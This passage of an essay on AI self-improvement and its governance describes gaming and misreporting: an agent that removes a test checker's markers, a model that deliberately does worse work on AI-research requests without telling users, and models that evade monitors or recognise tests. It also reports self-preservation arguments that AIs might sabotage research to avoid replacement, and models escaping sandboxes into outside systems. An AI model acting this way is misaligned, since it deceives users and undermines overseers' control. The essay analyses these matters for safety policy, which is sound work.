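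Another approach gives up certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this with "mathematical sketches" of agents that follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Such an agent carries out a threat if making it was a good policy, even when retaliating now brings no benefit. It therefore does not need to add a taste for revenge to its goals, as in the most realistic of Omohundro's exceptions.

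The simplest result is about an agent that chooses its responses to every possible situation in one calculation. Demski and colleagues proved that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. This is because any plan that includes self-modification has an equally good alternative that produces the same outward behaviour without it. But no real agent can work out all its responses in advance, and one that did would have no later decisions to make, so it would not face the question of whether to trust its future self.

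They then consider an agent that makes one decision at a time and knows only the method by which it will make later ones. This case is closer to the original problem, and the result still holds, but only under severe restrictions. Each self-modification may change only one future response. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, which they compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before finding it. They conjecture that a theory of reasoning under limited computing power could remove some of these assumptions, but nobody has worked out such a theory.

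They also mention a difficulty that better mathematics may not remove. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because some consequences always lie in the future. It has to rely on its reasoning about the change, which is what's in doubt.

Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that require proof, as the Gödel machine does. The self-modifying systems that people have built accept changes on much weaker evidence, so the theorem doesn't constrain them, and nothing guarantees that their goals will survive.

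### An AI with an alignment problem of its own

If a system cares about its goals and can't be sure they will survive an upgrade, it may decide not to upgrade. Salib bases his case on this. He accepts Omohundro's premise that a capable AI will protect its goals, but he doubts it could improve itself without endangering them. A more capable system with different goals would threaten the AI that created it for the same reasons it would threaten people.

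A trained system doesn't necessarily adopt the goal in its objective function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training. An AI that trained its successor with the same objective function it was trained with might therefore produce a system with different goals. Salib cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI to open chests with keys and rewarded it only for opening chests. In training, there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key increased its reward. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it went on collecting keys it had no use for.

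Salib applies this to an AI that makes paper clips. Suppose training rewarded the AI for making clips, and it came to value *bending* metal into clips. It trains a successor with the same formula, and the successor discovers that casting clips in a mould is faster and comes to value casting. The successor is a great improvement by the formula, but it is a dangerous rival to the first AI because it wants the world's metal for casting. The first AI can't solve this by copying its actual goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of weights that it can't interpret.

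Salib and Omohundro disagree on this point. A seed AI with readable code might write out its goal and check each new version against it, as Omohundro expected. A neural network would first have to find out what its goal is. If trained networks have stable goals of their own, Salib seems right that an upgrade would put those goals at greater risk than it would a seed AI's.

Whether an AI would hold back also depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning the result. An AI that can already align its successors has no reason to fear them. One that can improve itself but doesn't see the risk will keep doing so until it does see it. Salib thinks an AI will most likely learn to recognise the risk first, then to improve itself, and then to align the result, because that is the order of difficulty for people. Most people can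 follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, only a small number of researchers can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment.

If that ordering is right, AIs would understand the danger before they could improve themselves. In 2024 Salib therefore predicted that progress would plateau at roughly the human level, "at least if AIs have their way". Competition might push them to go ahead anyway, as it seems to push people, but he thinks AIs could cooperate more easily than people can, for example by showing each other their code. They might also sabotage human research to avoid being replaced.

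Events since then have not matched Salib's prediction. Anthropic estimates that Claude now leads part of the company's research, and METR found that progress was speeding up. Salib noted that GPT-4 could already explain why an AI might fear its successor, so today's models can't be helping to build their successors out of ignorance of the argument. He could reply that people are directing this work and that he predicted only what AIs would choose for themselves. But any reasons the models have to refuse have had little visible effect.

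The most likely explanation is that Salib's argument depends on the AI caring a lot about its own long-term goals. He concedes in a footnote that people might use systems with no model of their own goals to improve AI, and he calls this a serious danger. He doesn't count such systems as self-improving. That definition is reasonable, but it makes his conclusion much less reassuring, since runaway improvement requires only that each system helps to make a better one. SEAL and AIDE², for example, needed no goals of their own to improve, because people had set up a loop and started it.

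A system with weak or short-lived goals would also have little reason to refuse. If a coding assistant aims only to finish the current task, a successor with different goals next month doesn't interfere with that aim. Two of the three agents that Everitt and colleagues describe would also go ahead with the change. The ignorant agent doesn't foresee how a change would affect its behaviour, and the hedonistic agent would welcome a new goal that was easier to satisfy.

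Even an AI with strong goals might risk an upgrade that could change them. Suppose it expects to achieve 20% of what it wants without upgrading, 90% if it upgrades and keeps its goals, and nothing if the upgrade changes them. It should then upgrade if the chance of keeping its goals is more than 20/90, or about 22%. Salib himself points out that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. An AI that expects people to replace it soon has even less to lose, so it might accept a lower chance of keeping its goals.

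### Upgrades kept for their test scores

Omohundro, Everitt and Salib imagine a system that judges each upgrade by its own goals. In most self-modification experiments so far, the software has instead kept whatever changes scored well on a test. A change can therefore spread even if no one, including the AI, wanted it. The software will also keep a change that lets an agent pass the test without doing the work, as happened when one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents removed the markers its checker looked for.

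How often this could happen depends partly on how readily the underlying model cheats. Even a low rate can matter when real improvements are rare. AIDE² accepted only seven of the 99 rewrites it tried in its main run. Suppose that 7% of honest attempts at an upgrade are real improvements, and that every cheat fools the test. For a range of hypothetical cheating rates, the table shows how many of the accepted upgrades would then be fakes:

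| Share of attempts that are cheats | Fakes among accepted upgrades |
|---|---|
| 1% | 13% |
| 5% | 43% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |

These figures are probably too pessimistic, because a good evaluator would catch many of the cheats. But the calculation covers only one round. If an accepted change makes later versions more likely to cheat, the next round starts with a higher rate of cheating, and after enough rounds the system may be very good at passing tests and not much better at anything else.

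Cheating doesn't have to increase, though. In the tests on kernels, AIDE²'s research agent produced misleading gains less often after its rewrites than before, even though nobody had selected for honesty.

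## Which upgrade powers designers can grant, limit or withhold

Designers could forbid an AI to upgrade itself as a precaution, since an upgrade may change its goals and a test may reward cheating. The AI could still learn or help to build a successor, so the ban would not keep it at the level of ability its designers chose. But the ban could be worthwhile if it removed some of the hardest safety problems.

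### An AI that does not improve itself

Yudkowsky calls a machine built under such a ban a "known-algorithm non-self-improving" AI. Its builders would understand the algorithms they put into it, and it would not modify itself extensively. It could get its power from scale instead, perhaps by running something like deep learning on one of the world's largest computing clusters. Yudkowsky imagines a system that could work out how proteins fold and design nanotechnology while people continuously monitored its processes and the problems it was solving.

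Preventing an AI from rewriting itself would make several problems much simpler. Its builders would not have to show that its goals survive a rewrite. They would also have less trouble tying those goals to the right things in the world, which is hard if an AI keeps replacing the concepts it thinks with. Limiting its dangerous abilities would be easier too, since tests of the system would stay accurate for longer.

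A system banned from improving itself loses whatever it could have gained by doing so, and nobody knows how much that is. If it is a lot, a developer who accepts the ban may fall behind one who does not. This is one reason Yudkowsky's institute did not restrict its research to designs with such a ban. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of most known proteins without rewriting itself, so that part of the example did not need self-improvement. But AlphaFold does one job, so its success is weak evidence that a general system could keep up under the same ban.

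An AI might improve itself even if its builders intend that it won't. People cannot rewrite their brains, but they invented calculators because they wanted to do arithmetic differently from how a brain does it. An AI that would prefer to think differently might also build itself tools, and its supervisors might not catch every case.

### Locks and aversions

In 2008, Omohundro considered two ways to enforce a ban on self-modification and argued that neither would hold for long. The first is to lock the system out of its own machine code. In his view, an intelligent system pursuing a goal would treat the lock as just another problem to solve, and would go to great lengths to get past it if the payoff were large enough. He expected an arms race of measures and countermeasures.

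The second is an aversion built into the system, such as "revulsion" at changing its own code. Designers could easily add one for any specific kind of self-improvement, but other changes would still help the system to reach its goals. It could respect the aversion and get the same benefits by building a separate, improved version of itself. Omohundro thought that such a system would have endless ways around an internal restriction unless its designers formulated it extremely carefully.

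He is right that a ban on one method leaves others open, but his stronger claim, that the system will look for them, depends on its goals. The system must have a goal that an upgrade would help with, realise this, and care more about that goal than about respecting the restriction. A coding assistant that aims only to finish today's task gains nothing from an upgrade that takes effect next month. If Salib is right, even an AI with long-term goals might decline an upgrade for fear of losing them. A system that wanted to stay within the spirit of its permissions would not look for gaps, though nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI will want this.

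Locks can fail against systems with much more modest aims, however. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (reported by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over what he says are at least 80 escapes by AI agents from test environments. These incidents are evidence that a capable model may cross a barrier while doing an assigned task, even without the lasting goals Omohundro had in mind, but they are not evidence that any model was trying to improve itself.

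An imperfect lock can still be useful, though it is a poor choice as the only safeguard. It stops accidents and less capable systems, and an attempt to get past it gives monitors something to detect.

### Permissions for a coding assistant

The company with the coding assistant can grant some powers of self-improvement, withhold others and attach a different check to each.

| Permission | What it allows | Likely gain | Main risk | Suitable check |
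|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep notes | Changing the text it reads in later sessions | Small | A bad lesson carries over | People can read and delete notes; software blocks forbidden actions |
| Edit its scaffold | New tools, prompts and control loops, within seconds | Large if the model lacks good tools, up to any ceiling its frozen weights set | Its abilities grow between reviews | A log of every edit, a way to undo it, and new tests after substantial changes |
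| Edit its tests | Changing what counts as success | A better evaluator, if the edits are honest | It passes without improving | A final test that it cannot edit |
| Train its weights | Changing skills and habits throughout the model | Moderate to large | Habits that nobody planned or can read in the weights | Full testing before the new version goes into service; a saved copy of the old one |
| Edit training code | Changing a successor's data, rewards and architecture | Possibly the largest, after weeks or months | A successor with different goals | Human review of the code, approval of each training run, and safety tests |
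| Buy computing power or start other agents | More experiments, copies and helper programs | Depends on how much useful work is waiting | Helpers that lack its restrictions | A spending limit, and the same restrictions on every helper |

The tests are the most important thing to protect, because the checks on most of the other permissions rely on them. But protecting them can limit improvement, since the Red Queen Gödel Machine kept improving partly because its evaluators could change. Its designers let the evaluators develop but kept a set of trusted examples outside the system's control, and the company could do the same.

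The company also has to consider how permissions combine. An assistant that is allowed to edit its scaffold and buy computing power could train a new network and add it as a tool, even if it isn't allowed to train its own weights. Someone who approved the two permissions separately might never have decided whether to allow that.

Some changes are much easier to undo than others. A person can delete a note in a moment and restore an old scaffold almost as quickly. Going back to old weights is also simple if the company has kept them, but it does not undo anything the new version did. If the company has published a successor's weights, it cannot recall them.

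### Reviews that depend on retraining

Company safety rules often treat a newly trained model as the thing to test. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already call for tests with strong scaffolds. But a new assessment mostly follows an event in training, such as the end of a post-training run or a jump in the effective computing power behind a model. If an agent rewrites its scaffold between assessments, nothing prompts another assessment.

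AIDE² and the Self-Improving Coding Agent both improved without changing any model's weights, so comparing the weights before and after would not have revealed the change. If a company reviews its coding assistant only when it retrains the model, every four months, and the assistant edits its scaffold once a day, the scaffold will go through about 120 versions between reviews.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues contrast scaffold rewrites with retraining and with extra attempts within a fixed setup. A check on the weights will detect retraining, and extra attempts can produce only a limited range of results.

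Full safety tests after every edit would be expensive, and most edits are trivial. A scaffold can also keep growing while its gains shrink, so testing whenever it grows would cause false alarms. A better rule might require new tests whenever the agent adds a tool it wrote or its score on a hidden set of tasks rises by more than a few points. Nobody has yet run an experiment to measure how much scaffold changes can extend what a frozen model can do, but the results from self-editing agents are reason enough to track those changes.

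Newer proposals still concentrate on training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. The requirement would be stricter than most, but it would not apply to an agent that improves through changes to its scaffold rather than through training.

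### Red lines and thresholds

In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This included creating new systems of similar or greater ability, whereas the old premise mistakenly treated self-rewriting as the only danger. The statement was not binding and did not specify how detailed the approval must be. Approving each change to a training program gives a person real control over it, much more than approving a month of automated experiments in advance.

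Companies have mostly chosen thresholds instead, which allow a model to become more capable but require stronger safeguards when it does. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed them against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries, to find out what each company had committed to do. The frameworks' wording matters more now because new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account.

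The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. One sign would be a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Both definitions concern how much a model contributes to making better AI. Neither mentions whether it can edit its own code, which is less relevant.

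In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI has released to the public at its High level for AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, fell below that level. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI for admitting that Astra reached the High level instead of dodging the question. He sees some value in OpenAI's extra monitoring and alignment checks but doubts they would be enough when it mattered most. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and that it shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested.

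A group of California nonprofits has sued five groups of developers, asking a court to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. Such a ban would be close to the Beijing red line, but legally binding. A court would have to decide whether an AI is directing research or only assisting, which is already hard to tell in companies where models propose, run and interpret experiments.

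Existing laws focus more on publicly released models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, applies its risk process to released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around oversight. A company can use a model to build its successor for months before releasing either, so much of the self-improvement may happen before the full process applies.

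### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, employee use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

In the research stage, OpenAI trains models in isolated computing environments without live internet access. It tests the barriers by having teams of its own models try to get out, and it monitors everything its frontier research models do. If a model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI does not claim that its barriers are impossible to breach.

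An earlier response was much slower. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the model kept working for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI also has stricter controls in research because its researchers sometimes use far larger setups than the public does. It gives the example of a team of 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The same weights can evidently need different precautions depending on the scaffold around them.

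In the second stage, a model gets the access it would need to help build its successor. According to 日本時事新聞, models that employees use can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and computing infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. It tests models for alignment beforehand, including whether they get around safety restrictions, and monitors all their activity afterwards. By default, employees who use its coding tool Codex must also run an automatic reviewer that sends risky operations back to them for a decision.

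These two stages are in some tension. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation because, it says, nobody can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees start using the model for real work, OpenAI relies instead on alignment, automatic filters and monitoring, just when the model can access the company's code. The extra tests done by then are a reason to trust the model more. But if newer models are getting better at recognising tests and evading monitors, these safeguards could weaken just as that access becomes more valuable.

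OpenAI's safeguards also use resources that could have gone into research. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives some idea of the scale. A company that runs such checks while its rivals do not has less computing power left for experiments, so it will be under pressure to loosen the checks.

### Anthropic's limits on other people's AI research

A developer can also limit how much its model helps outsiders build better AI. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it restricted the model's help with frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or building the software that trains large models. In the system card, a document on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic justified the limits by saying that recent models were increasingly able to speed up their own development. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic,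 from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Fable 5 openly handed risky requests about biology or cybersecurity to a weaker model. When asked for help with AI development, it would answer but deliberately do a worse job, without telling users. Willison (2026), a software developer who drew attention to the passage, objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

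Many researchers were angrier, and Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease might also involve AI development.

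Anthropic apologised within days and stopped hiding the limits, but kept them in place. Willison reported that flagged requests now go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden one could be narrower and would interrupt fewer legitimate users. This is a real engineering advantage, but the secrecy left users unable to trust any answer about AI development. A researcher who unknowingly received bad advice could have wasted weeks on it or drawn false conclusions about safety.

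Making the limits visible did not address an objection from Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI. He argued that a company that wants to slow recursive self-improvement should let everyone except itself use the best model for frontier research. That company would then stop advancing while others caught up. Howard does not want to slow self-improvement, and his proposal would help rivals that may be less careful. But he is right that Anthropic's policy restricts everyone except the company best placed to start runaway self-improvement.

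In a November 2026 video for investors, which Willison transcribed, Anthropic says that its Mythos model got Claude running on a new family of chips in three days, a job that used to take dozens of engineers months. It also expects Claude to find "compute multipliers" entirely by itself. These improvements let a company train an equally good model with less computing power, so a fourfold multiplier cuts the computing power needed to a quarter. Having told investors this, Anthropic will find it hard to withhold upgrade powers from its own models.

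### Commitments to pause

Thresholds do little unless a company is willing to stop when a model crosses one. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, which was the first time it had paused any AI development for safety reasons, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had rated an unreleased model, Astra, a Critical cybersecurity risk, and its framework committed it to pausing at that level while it worked out further safeguards. The company has since released models that it rates Critical for cybersecurity, so in practice the threshold led to a delay and stronger precautions.

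In February, by contrast, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. One reasonable argument for this is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Anthropic maintains that its commitment to scaling safely has not changed. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic says its guardrails prevent the kinds of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

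ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed with chief executive Dario Amodei's calls to slow down. Those calls could be sincere, since Amodei may want everyone to slow down together but be unwilling to do it alone. Still, a company that decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough has given up a promise that outsiders could hold it to.

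### Outside reviews

If the company makes that decision, somebody else needs to check its reasoning. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low. The report covers measures including sandboxes, human review of code changes, protection of the weights and monitoring of internal use. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation, that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

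In METR's October review of part of this report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low. But they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, there is less reason for confidence as the models become more capable.

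The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Outsiders have since gained more access. On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can redact confidential information.

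A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dealt directly with AI that automates AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed. An early warning is much less useful if outsiders learn only months later that the threshold may have been crossed.

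More openness also risks speeding up other AI developers, and Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could do this. That reason is plausible, since the best evidence that a company has found a way to improve AI faster may also show how to do it, but it is also convenient for the company. A reasonable compromise is to let reviewers see everything and say publicly whether a redaction affected their conclusions, though the public still has to trust their judgment.
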